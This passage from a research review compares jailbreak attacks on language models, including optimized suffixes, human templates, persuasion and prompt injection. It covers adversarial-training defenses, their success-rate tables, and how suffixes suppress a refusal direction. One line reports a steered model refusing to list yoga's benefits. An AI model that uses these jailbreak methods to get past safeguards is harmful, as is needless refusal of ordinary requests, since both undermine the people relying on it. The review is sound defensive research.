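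Red-team data doesn't always produce this pattern either. The makers of Koala 7B, a model based on the original Llama, included adversarial prompts from Anthropic's data to improve safety. It still complied with 38.3% of direct requests, and GCG succeeded 60.5% of the time. Baichuan 2 7B was red-teamed and trained with a harmlessness reward model, but human templates succeeded on 27.2% of attempts and GCG on 61.5%. How Meta used its prompts, and how many it used, probably mattered more than just having them.

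Differences in attack strength must also explain some of the gap between 0.8% and 32.5%. GCG searched for a new suffix on each model, while people had written the fixed templates earlier, often for ChatGPT. PAIR adapts its prompts but makes far fewer attempts than GCG. Zeng and colleagues' persuasion prompts, a stronger readable attack, had a much higher success rate on the same 7B model.

Meta had most of what it needed for a controlled test, but it did not report a suffix search on any of its model variants. It trained six variants on different shares of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, from 0% to 100%, and kept the roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples the same. It also compared a checkpoint trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage with one trained without them. In both experiments, more safety training raised the scores that Meta's own reward models gave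 to responses on its own test prompts.

Running GCG on the six variants would show whether more safety data makes suffixes less effective. The variants also differ in how many harmful requests they were trained on, so testing whether the adversarial wording mattered would require another variant trained on the same requests in plain language.

Over-refusal probably isn't the main reason for Llama 2 Chat's low attack success rates. After training on all of Meta's safety data, the model mistakenly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's ordinary helpfulness tests. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look adversarial, and that share rose as Meta added safety data.

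### Adding red-team prompts to instruction tuning

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried a simpler form of red-team training in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They wanted to train on optimized suffixes, but generating them took too much compute, so they instead used human-written prompts from a large dataset that Anthropic had collected by red-teaming.

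They fine-tuned the original 7B Llama on Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions and answers, but replaced 20% of the training examples with red-team prompts that had a stock apology as the correct answer. They also took a model already trained on Alpaca and trained it for another 500 steps on the same mixture. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of Davinci-003.

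| Training | Direct request (%) | With optimized suffix (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca only | 95 | 96 | 48.5 |
| Alpaca mixed with red-team prompts | 94 | 96 | 45.0 |
| Alpaca, then 500 mixed steps | 89 | 95 | 47.4 |

Training on human red-team prompts made almost no difference to how often optimized suffixes succeeded. Jain and colleagues were not surprised, since the training included no optimized prompts.

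A more basic problem is that the models barely learned to refuse. Even the best one complied with 89% of direct requests, so it had little protection that could have transferred to suffixes. This training recipe failed, but the result is weak evidence about a model like Llama 2 Chat, which refuses nearly all direct requests.

The suffix test was also fairly weak, although this didn't matter when nearly every attack succeeded. The researchers apparently optimized their suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, then reused it on the new models without optimizing it again. Their phrase-matching judge could also have counted harmless or nonsensical answers as successes.

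A harsher version of the training also lowered the probability of the harmful answers recorded in the red-team dataset. With 20% red-team prompts, the model repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. With 10% or 5%, it still failed, repeating a single token for almost every prompt, and the researchers did not measure its robustness. Perhaps the loss lacked a cut-off like the one Xhonneux and colleagues used to limit how far training could lower the probability of harmful answers.

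### Training on many kinds of readable attack

Two projects from 2024 trained models on much wider collections of readable attacks. Language models wrote most of the prompts, so the prompts aren't strictly human red-team data, but they use the same sorts of role-play, authority and fictional framing as human-written attacks.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) collected attacks in a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each round, a language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it for another. A judge then compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the prompt that got the more unsafe response stays. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 7B Chat, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked.

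The search can choose its own harmful requests and so find ones the model handles badly, which may be why this result seems to contradict the model's low rates on HarmBench. When the researchers limited the search to JailbreakBench's 100 requests and generated 1,000 prompts, the benchmark's classifier counted successes on only seven requests.

They then built 15 grids, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the trained model, the success rate was 39%. Training made the model much safer, but replaying prompts it hadn't seen in training greatly understated its remaining weakness.

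Samvelyan and colleagues also report that PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero, but that result depends heavily on the judge. Before the training, Llama Guard classified 14 PAIR attacks as successful, while JailbreakBench's classifier found only one. If the stricter classifier was right, PAIR's success rate had almost no room to fall.

The main results include no tests on optimized suffixes. The experiments started from a model that GCG was known to break, so running GCG before and after the training would have directly tested transfer. They also had no control model trained on the same requests in plain language.

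*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) has such a control, at least for readable attacks. The researchers collected tactics from jailbreaks that real users had tried, then had language models write jailbreaks for each harmful request using two to seven of those tactics. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains these jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

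They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three results columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused. All figures are percentages.

| Safety data added | Direct requests | Human templates | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
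|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain requests | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-like prompts | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Both, harmful examples only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Both, with harmless examples | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training on plain requests almost eliminated compliance with direct requests, but human-written templates still succeeded 43.7% of the time. Training on jailbreak-like prompts reduced that rate to 16.0%. This is good evidence of transfer between two sets of readable jailbreaks, although the sets are closely related because WildJailbreak's tactics came from real users.

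The training data had to include harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Without any harmless examples, the model refused more than half of these prompts, apparently because it had learned to treat the style itself as a reason to refuse. R2D2's training had no equivalent. Leaving out the harmless examples also raised the success rate of human-written templates from 14.0% to 36.7%, and it is unclear why.

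The paper's safety tests cover direct requests, templates and its own readable attacks, but no suffix search. The researchers had estimated that GCG would take about 15 hours on one A100 to produce 30 attacks for one request, which was too long for their comparison of attack diversity. But testing a defense needs only one suffix per request. At HarmBench's 20 minutes per suffix, 100 requests would take about 33 GPU-hours for each model.

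So neither project's training has been tested against re-optimized suffixes. Running GCG on the plain-request and jailbreak-trained versions of WildTeaming's model would be especially useful, because it would separate any benefit of the jailbreaks from that of ordinary refusal training. PAP-AT, which trains a model on persuasion prompts alone, allows a similar comparison for a narrower range of attacks.

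Researchers have run similar tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to process, such as a web page. The defenses StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore simple injected instructions. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests such defenses with Checkpoint-GCG, which uses copies of the model saved during training. The attack finds a suffix for an early copy, starts the search on a later copy from that suffix, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. Starting from earlier suffixes also worked against a model trained to refuse plain harmful requests. An ordinary search can therefore fail even though a working suffix exists. Outside attackers rarely have the saved copies, so the method is mainly useful to developers auditing their own models. Ignoring an instruction in a document is also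 a different task from refusing a harmful request, so the parallel is limited.

### Commercial models

Outsiders usually don't have the weights of closed models, so they must either reuse suffixes optimized on open models or use attacks that need only the model's replies. Mazeika and colleagues reused suffixes they had optimized jointly on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. The results below, in percent, are for 2023 models, which companies have long since replaced.

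| Model | Direct request | Human templates | Carried-over suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June | 21.3 | 24.5 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November | 33.0 | 2.8 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4, June | 21.0 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November | 9.3 | 2.6 | 22.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0 | 12.1 | 18.0 |

The OpenAI models allow a rough comparison over time. In both cases, transferred suffixes worked slightly more often on the newer version, even though human templates became much less effective. Whatever OpenAI changed to stop the templates did not help against suffixes. OpenAI may have trained on human jailbreaks circulating at the time, but it did not disclose enough to confirm this.

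On GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the transferred suffixes worked about as often as direct requests, but a search on these models' own weights might still have succeeded. Llama 2 70B Chat allows a comparison because its weights are open and it was not one of the four models used to optimize the transferred suffixes. Those suffixes succeeded on it 22.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% when GCG ran on the model itself. The gap could be larger for a commercial model, which is less closely related to those four models.

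Filters make low rates even harder to interpret. As far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, OpenAI's models had no filters when used through the API. Claude and Gemini had filters that the researchers couldn't turn off, so Claude 2.1's rate of 2.6% might be due as much to a filter as to training. A very simple filter can stop ordinary GCG suffixes. Without changing the models, Jain and colleagues blocked any prompt whose text was too improbable, and at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes got through on each of five open models. The filter also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions.

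The 2023 rates can't be used to estimate how newer commercial models respond to suffixes, because both the models and their filters have changed. New tests by outsiders would also be hard to interpret, since a low success rate could come from safety training, a filter or suffixes that don't suit the model. To show that human red-team data caused it, the developer would have to turn off the filters and run a suffix search on two versions of the model, one trained with the red-team prompts and one trained on the same requests in plain language.

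## What happens when the same model is trained on one kind of attack at a time?

Two studies trained the same models on one kind of attack at a time and tested them on others, and their results seem to conflict. In *MixAT*, training on persuasion prompts alone stopped nearly all persuasion attacks on most models, but GCG usually worked about as well as before. In a 2026 experiment with a defense called AttentionSwitch, models trained on human templates rejected about 97.5% of GCG prompts. That result is limited evidence of transfer, because models trained on plain harmful requests did almost as well and the GCG prompts had apparently been made for the undefended models.

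### Training on persuasion prompts alone

*MixAT* includes a baseline called PAP-AT, whose only harmful training examples are persuasion prompts. Each prompt uses one of Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques, chosen at random. The training combines the same three kinds of loss as R2D2 (away, toward and utility). It runs for 300 updates and changes only the LoRA adapters, a small set of added weights. Training Zephyr this way took 2 hours 50 minutes on two A100s.

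The researchers then ran a new GCG search against each trained model, with the standard 500 rounds. They estimated that attacking 240 behaviours this way would take six days on one A100 per model, so they used 40 behaviours. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after PAP-AT.

| Model | Persuasion prompts | GCG | Human templates | PAIR | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
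| Zephyr 7B | 87.5 → 2.5 | 85.0 → 55.0 | 100.0 → 57.5 | 97.5 → 15.0 | 85.0 → 17.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5 → 10.0 | 80.0 → 50.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 95.0 → 65.0 | 80.0 → 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.0 → 2.5 | 47.5 → 52.5 | 82.5 → 40.0 | 67.5 → 22.5 | 25.0 → 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 5.0 | 57.5 → 55.0 | 100.0 → 35.0 | 77.5 → 22.5 | 30.0 → 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.5 → 10.0 | 70.0 → 67.5 | 100.0 → 2.5 | 82.5 → 50.0 | 15.0 → 5.0 |
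| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.0 → 35.0 | 70.0 → 80.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 97.5 → 92.5 | 10.0 → 17.5 |

The clearest results come from Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 14B, each tested on 40 behaviours. Across the three models, persuasion prompts succeeded in 68 of 120 cases before training and 7 after. Suffixes optimized with GCG succeeded in 70 cases both before and after.

Qwen2.5 32B is a poor test of transfer because the training barely worked. Persuasion prompts still succeeded on 35% of behaviours, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55.0%. The increase in GCG's success rate is therefore weak evidence about how training against persuasion affects suffix attacks.

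GCG's success rate fell by 30 points on Zephyr and Mistral. Before training, both models complied with at least 80% of direct requests, and afterward they refused most of them. Some of the protection against GCG may come simply from learning to refuse harmful requests. *MixAT* has no control trained on the same requests without the persuasive wording, so it can't show how much the wording contributed.

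Protection against human templates ranged from almost complete on Qwen2.5 14B to none on Mistral and Qwen2.5 32B. The counting method may exaggerate these differences, since a single effective template could keep the attack success rate at 100%.

PAP-AT also helped against rewriting attacks. Averaged over the six models, PAIR's success rate fell from 86% to 45% and TAP's from 73% to 32%. This is expected, since PAIR's attacker often uses appeals to logic and authority. On harmful requests from XSTest, PAP-AT reduced PAIR's success rate against Zephyr from 90.0% to 2.5%, while PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 87.5%. The researchers did not run GCG on the XSTest requests.

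Over-refusal probably doesn't explain much of this. The PAP-AT models answered between 71.6% and 94.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, and a model that just refused more often should also have resisted GCG.

### How much of this could be chance?

Each behaviour counts for 2.5 points, so GCG succeeded on two more behaviours with Llama 3 and one fewer with Qwen2.5 14B, and neither change is meaningful.

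Repeated tests also give different results. Three GCG runs against undefended Zephyr succeeded 85.0%, 92.5% and 95.0% of the time, and *MixAT* reports a rate of 75.0% in another experiment. In a second set of results for PAP-AT on Zephyr, GCG succeeded 47.5% of the time instead of the 55.0% in the table, PAIR 32.5% instead of 15.0%, and direct requests 25.0% instead of 17.5%. Direct requests involve no search, so the second set may come from a separately trained copy of the model.

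On Zephyr, PAP-AT reduced GCG's success by between 27% and 50%, depending on which of these figures one compares, and reduced the success of persuasion by 97%. Chance could therefore change the size of this gap, but it's very unlikely to account for all of it.

A small benefit is harder to rule out on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 14B. If the 120 cases were independent, the difference between the rates before and after training would have a standard error of about 6 points. A true reduction of 10 points could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, though not one as large as the 51 points PAP-AT achieved against persuasion on these models.

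### Adding embedding shifts and suffixes

The main method in *MixAT* applies CAT's embedding shifts on top of persuasion prompts. Rewriting a request moves it to a different point in embedding space, and the shifts cover the region around that point. By default, about half of the training batches contain persuasion prompts and half contain plain requests, with shifts applied to both. The researchers varied this mix on Zephyr and got the following success rates, in percent.

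| Training | Persuasion prompts | PAIR | Human templates | GCG | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 98.8 |
| Persuasion prompts (PAP-AT) | 2.5 | 15.0 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 94.0 |
| Plain requests with shifts | 47.5 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 45.6 |
| Persuasion prompts with shifts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 93.6 |
| Default MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 74.0 |
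| MixAT with 10% GCG examples | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 56.4 |

Adding embedding shifts to the persuasion prompts lowered GCG's success rate from 55.0% to 2.5%, and the model still answered about the same share of harmless requests. The 2.5% figure may be lucky, since GCG's rate ranged from 2.5% to 15.0% across ten versions of MixAT with different shares of persuasion prompts, but even 15.0% is far below 55.0%. Compliance with harmless requests is much less stable, as models from three training runs with the default settings answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest.

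A variant called DualAT trains on one kind of attack per batch, either persuasion prompts without shifts or plain requests with shifts. GCG succeeded on 10.0% of behaviours when about half of the batches used shifts, 30.0% when a tenth did, and 55.0% when none did. Persuasion prompts succeeded on 2.5% in all three cases. Protection against suffixes therefore seems to depend on the shifts, while a moderate share of persuasion prompts is enough to protect against persuasion.

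After training with the default version of MixAT, GCG still succeeded on 22.5% of behaviours on Llama 3 and 40.0% on Mistral. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training examples with GCG prompts, using 100 search rounds for each suffix instead of 500. This reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% on each of the three models they tried (Zephyr, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B). The share of behaviours broken by at least one attack fell from 15.0% to 7.5% on Zephyr, from 25.0% to 15.0% on Llama 3 and from 15.0% to 5.0% on Qwen.

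This small share of suffixes made training take about eight times as long. On a single H200 processor, training time rose from 2 hours 5 minutes to 16 hours for Zephyr, and from 1 hour 40 minutes to 12 hours 50 minutes for Llama 3. The low attack rates on Llama 3 also came with a loss of usefulness. The default version answered only 40.0% of harmless XSTest requests and the version with GCG examples answered 47.6%, compared with 84.4% for PAP-AT.

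### Training on fifteen examples of one attack

For transfer from suffixes to readable attacks, *MixAT* has only its re-test of R2D2, because its researchers trained no model of their own on GCG prompts alone. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, tested both directions on the same models. Their defense works on attention heads, the parts of a model's layers that collect information from earlier tokens. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and multiplies the output of some heads by a factor $\alpha$:

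$$\hat{\mathbf{o}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{o}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{q}}^\top \mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{o}$ is the head's output and $\tilde{\mathbf{q}}$ is a rescaled version of its query, the vector of $d$ numbers that determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the factor can scale a head to between a fifth and five times its usual strength, depending on the prompt. Training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ and selects which 20% of the heads to adjust.

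Obidov and colleagues trained on 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the undefended model's own answers. The refusals matched the way each model already refused. The loss makes these replies more likely but, unlike PAP-AT's, has no term that directly penalizes harmful openings.

The standard training set contains direct requests, human templates and GCG prompts in equal numbers. For the transfer experiment, the researchers trained three separate versions on 15 harmful prompts of a single kind. They tested each version on five models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, using 235 new prompts per attack. Their results are rejection rates, so 97.5% rejection corresponds to an attack success rate of 2.5%. Averaged over the five models, the figures in percent are:

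| Harmful training prompts | Direct requests rejected | Human templates rejected | GCG prompts rejected | PAIR prompts rejected | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 8.6 |
| Direct requests | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 10.3 |
| Human templates | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 11.1 |
| GCG prompts | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 11.4 |

Protection appears to transfer very well when the trained models are compared with undefended ones. Training on GCG prompts reduced the success rate of human templates by 85%, from 42.8% to 6.3%. Training on human templates reduced the success rate of GCG prompts by 92%, from 30.5% to 2.5%. The trained models refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, so over-refusal can't explain these reductions.

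### What the plain-request control changes

The version trained on direct requests is the control that most earlier experiments lacked. Its training data contained no suffixes or templates, but it rejected 94.4% of human-written templates, slightly more than the version trained on GCG prompts. All of the apparent transfer from suffixes to templates could therefore come from training on the harmful requests themselves.

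The number of prompts that got through makes this easier to see. There were 1,175 prompts of each kind across the five models.

| Harmful training prompts | Human templates that succeeded | GCG prompts that succeeded | PAIR prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 66 | 52 | 73 |
| Human templates | 13 | 29 | 18 |
| GCG prompts | 74 | 22 | 91 |

In the other direction, there is some sign of transfer. After training on human templates, 29 GCG prompts succeeded, compared with 52 after training on direct requests and 22 after training on GCG prompts. On OpenChat 3.5, however, more GCG prompts succeeded after template training (20) than after training on direct requests (13). The researchers repeated their standard training with three random seeds and got similar averages, but they don't report repeats for the single-attack versions. With only 15 harmful examples, the choice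 of examples could matter as much as the kind of attack.

Training on human templates also protected against PAIR better than training on direct requests did, while training on GCG prompts did slightly worse. If any single kind of attack makes a better training set than direct requests, it is human templates. But the control, trained on direct requests, already scored close to the maximum, so no other training set could have scored much higher.

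Training on direct requests may work so well here because human templates and GCG prompts both contain the original request word for word. The undefended models already rejected 90.4% of direct requests, so they mostly needed to learn to keep refusing when other text surrounded the request.

PAP-AT instead trains on persuasion prompts that reword the request, so the original wording never appears in training. After PAP-AT, Llama 3 still complied with 22.5% of direct requests, down only slightly from 25.0%. A GCG prompt is a direct request with a suffix, so the missing original wording may partly explain why template training seemed to help against GCG and persuasion training mostly did not, although both use readable jailbreaks. Adding some plain requests to PAP-AT, but no embedding shifts, would test this.

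### Were the GCG prompts made for the defended models?

The main tests of AttentionSwitch almost certainly reused GCG prompts optimized against the undefended models. Obidov and colleagues describe a separate experiment that optimized GCG prompts against the defended model. The GCG rejection rates on the undefended models are the same in both to two decimal places, so both probably used the same prompts on those models.

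The version trained on 15 direct requests had different results in the two experiments. It rejected 95.6% of the standard GCG prompts on average but only 88.9% when GCG ran against it. On DeepSeek 7B the rate fell from 92.8% to 71.5%. This 21-point gap suggests that the standard prompts were not re-optimized for each defended model, since the two tests would then have been nearly the same.

*MixAT* shows that replaying suffixes optimized against another model can be a misleading test of transfer. It tests the PAP-AT version of Zephyr with suffixes optimized against the undefended model. The table compares the resulting attack success rates, in percent, with those for AttentionSwitch.

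| Defended model | Replayed GCG prompts | Re-optimized GCG prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B with PAP-AT | 20.0 | 47.5 |
| AttentionSwitch trained on direct requests, five-model average | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| AttentionSwitch trained on direct requests, DeepSeek 7B only | 7.2 | 28.5 |

In this comparison, GCG succeeded on 75.0% of behaviours on undefended Zephyr. PAP-AT appeared to reduce that rate by 73% when tested with replayed suffixes, but the reduction was 37% with new ones. Testing only with replayed suffixes could have suggested that persuasion training protects fairly well against GCG.

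Researchers often replay suffixes to save computation. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) optimized GCG suffixes against a base model and replayed them on its fine-tuned versions, but it re-optimized PAIR and two other attacks for each version.

Obidov and colleagues re-optimized attacks only against the version trained on direct requests, not the versions trained on templates or GCG prompts. So the 97.5% rejection rate after template training can't be compared directly with GCG's 55.0% success rate on Zephyr after PAP-AT.

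An earlier defense by the same team, DDPO, has the same problem. It computes an extra vector from each prompt and inserts it into a late layer of the model. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, 2026) trained it on GCG prompts and human templates together. The average success rate over nine attacks fell to between 0.4% and 1.4% on five models, but the paper reports no attacks re-optimized against the defense. In the later AttentionSwitch experiments, new GCG searches succeeded against DDPO 14.7% of the time on average. The version of DDPO in those experiments was trained on only 15 direct requests, which probably also made it weaker.

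### Other reasons for the disagreement

Re-optimization explains only part of the conflict. When trained on direct requests, AttentionSwitch still reduced the average success rate of new GCG searches from 30.5% to 11.1% and of new PAIR attacks from 51.1% to 18.5%, a 64% reduction in each case. But PAP-AT gave no measurable protection against GCG on three of the models where it had worked well against persuasion.

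*MixAT* and the AttentionSwitch tests both used GCG against Llama 3.1 8B. GCG succeeded on the undefended model 57.5% of the time in *MixAT* but only 9.4% of the time in the AttentionSwitch tests, so the AttentionSwitch tests used an attack that rarely worked on this model even without a defense. The two studies used different requests and judges, and their GCG searches may also have differed in strength.

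**Refusal before training.** A difference in how often the models refused before training is unlikely to be the main cause. The models in the AttentionSwitch study rejected most direct requests from the start, whereas Zephyr complied with 85.0% of them. This could make the AttentionSwitch models easier to train with 15 examples. But the Llama and Qwen models in *MixAT* also refused at least 70% of direct requests, and PAP-AT did not protect them against GCG. If anything, GCG's success dropped most for the two models that had refused least.

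*MixAT* uses HarmBench's judge, and AttentionSwitch uses WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content and refusals. A human annotator who could not see WildGuard's verdicts agreed with it on 525 of 540 replies, and on 96.1% of the replies to harmful prompts. This agreement is much higher than *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) would suggest. That human audit found that judges in robustness tests were on average no better than chance. But many of the replies checked here were probably obvious refusals, which are easier to judge than vague or partly harmful answers.

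An error rate of about 4% could not explain the difference between success rates of 55% and 2.5%. But it is large compared with the differences between the single-attack versions of AttentionSwitch, whose success rates under GCG range from 1.9% to 4.4%. Even a few errors that affect one version more than another could change their order.

**Training method.** This probably matters a great deal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, compared several methods on the same 100 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks in the training data. They tested each model on 100 different requests from HarmBench, using ten human templates and attacks that adapt to the model, including GCG and PAIR. Attack success rates on Mistral 7B, in percent, were:

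| Training on plain requests | Human templates | GCG | PAIR | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 87.0 | 73.0 | 2.8 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 27.3 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 5.6 |
| DPO, milder setting | 7.7 | 28.0 | 41.0 | 17.6 |
| DPO, stronger setting | 0.4 | 1.0 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.4 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 7.2 |

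Refusal fine-tuning only makes a refusal more likely. It stopped many human templates but had almost no effect on GCG, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment on another copy of Mistral. DPO and Safe Unlearning also make harmful replies less probable. Circuit Breaker changes the model's activations while it processes a harmful reply, so that they point in a direction unrelated to the original one. With these other methods, a model can become very resistant to GCG without training on any suffixes.

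Zhang and colleagues think this works because different jailbreaks of the same request lead to similar harmful replies, so training against those replies can protect against jailbreaks the model has never seen. They also found that this training made harmful replies to requests outside the training set less likely. Some of those replies share steps or phrases with the replies in the training set.

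This also complicates the results for Zephyr and Mistral in *MixAT*. Refusal fine-tuning left GCG's success rate on Mistral almost unchanged in Zhang and colleagues' test, but PAP-AT reduced it from 80.0% to 50.0% in *MixAT*. The extra protection might come from the persuasive wording, or from the part of PAP-AT's loss that makes harmful openings less likely. Separating these explanations would require training a model with the same loss on plain requests.

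The loss alone can't explain why PAP-AT gave no protection against GCG on Llama 3, because DPO also makes harmful replies less likely and worked far better on Llama 3.1. The milder DPO setting reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 73.0% to 34.0%, and the stronger one reduced it to 2.0%. The length of the penalized text or the type of prompt could matter, since Zhang and colleagues penalized complete harmful replies to plainly worded requests, while PAP-AT penalizes harmful openings after persuasion prompts.

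AttentionSwitch makes harmful replies less likely only indirectly, by making refusals more likely, so its advantage over refusal fine-tuning must come from something else. It adjusts only a small number of values, which may prevent some of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning can do with few examples. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the standard set of 30 examples, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks on average but helpfully answered only 24.6% of ordinary prompts. With AttentionSwitch, the models rejected 96.6% of attacks and helpfully answered 97.7% of ordinary prompts.

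PAIR remained the most successful attack against Circuit Breaker and Safe Unlearning on Mistral. Zhang and colleagues found that the failures often involved open-ended requests, such as a persuasive article denying a historical atrocity. There are many ways to write such an article, so a few harmful replies in the training data cover a smaller share of the possible answers than they would for a request with a fixed set of steps.

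## Do the two kinds of attack defeat refusal in the same way inside the model?

The two kinds of attack probably defeat refusal in only partly the same way. Optimized suffixes and many readable jailbreaks weaken an internal signal that makes a model refuse, but they seem to do so differently. A suffix draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, while a rewriting attack changes how the request appears to the model. These findings come from different models and methods, and none of the studies measured the signal before and after training against suffixes or persuasion.

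If every successful jailbreak suppresses the same refusal signal inside the model, training that protects this signal should help against both optimized suffixes and human-written personas. If different attacks exploit different weaknesses, fixing one weakness can leave the others open. Both explanations could be partly right if the attacks start differently but end up suppressing the same signal. Transfer would then depend on whether training protects the signal itself or only blocks one way of suppressing it.

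Researchers have studied this question using correlations, probes and interventions. A correlation can show that the refusal signal is weaker when jailbreaks succeed, but the weakness might be a side effect. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to predict whether a jailbreak prompt will succeed. If it is accurate, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This can show that a signal can cause refusal, but not that real jailbreaks work by changing that signal.

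### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one such signal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found the refusal direction, which ReFAT removes during training. For each model, they computed the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and for each chat-template token between the user's text and the model's reply. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while otherwise changing the model little.

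Suppose an activation has only two components, and activations average (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first component. Removing that direction from an activation of (6, 3) leaves (0, 3).

Removing the direction at every layer and token made the models comply with many of 100 harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

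Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights so that a model could no longer produce the direction. On 159 HarmBench requests, this made Qwen 7B comply 79.2% of the time, almost the same as GCG's 79.5%. Llama 2 7B complied 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. With the system prompt, Llama 2 could therefore still refuse most requests without this direction.

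These interventions show that losing the signal is enough to break refusal in many models, but not that every jailbreak works by suppressing it. Removing the direction can also put a model in an unusual state. Yu and colleagues found that harmless prompts don't have values near zero along this direction in Llama 3 8B, so setting the value to zero doesn't make a harmful prompt look like a harmless one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of prompts and treats such interventions as tests of relevance, not as proof of how refusal works.

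### What suffixes do to the signal

Arditi and colleagues tested one optimized suffix on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. Adding a random suffix of the same length left the refusal direction strongly active, but adding the optimized suffix reduced its activation to about the level for harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is direct evidence of how a suffix can weaken the refusal signal, but it covers only one suffix on one small model.

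Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the connection on a much larger scale. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and generated 100 GCG suffixes per request for Qwen2.5 3B and for Llama 3.2 1B. For Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, they used one existing suffix per request.

They measured how far each suffix moved the activation away from refusal. With $\mathbf{a}$ for the activation on the plain request, $\mathbf{a}_s$ for the activation with the suffix and $\mathbf{v}$ for the refusal direction,

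$$\text{push} = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_s, \mathbf{v} \rangle.$$

They also measured the orthogonal shift, which is the size of the change in all other directions. For example, if the first component is refusal and a suffix moves an activation from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests they had not been optimized for, although on Vicuna, push considered alone had almost no relationship with success. In a regression that also included the orthogonal shift and how strongly the plain request activated refusal, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 2.4 on Llama 3.2 and 11.7 on Qwen, with the other features at their averages. The orthogonal shift also predicted success on all four models, so the refusal direction doesn't capture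 everything that a successful suffix changes.

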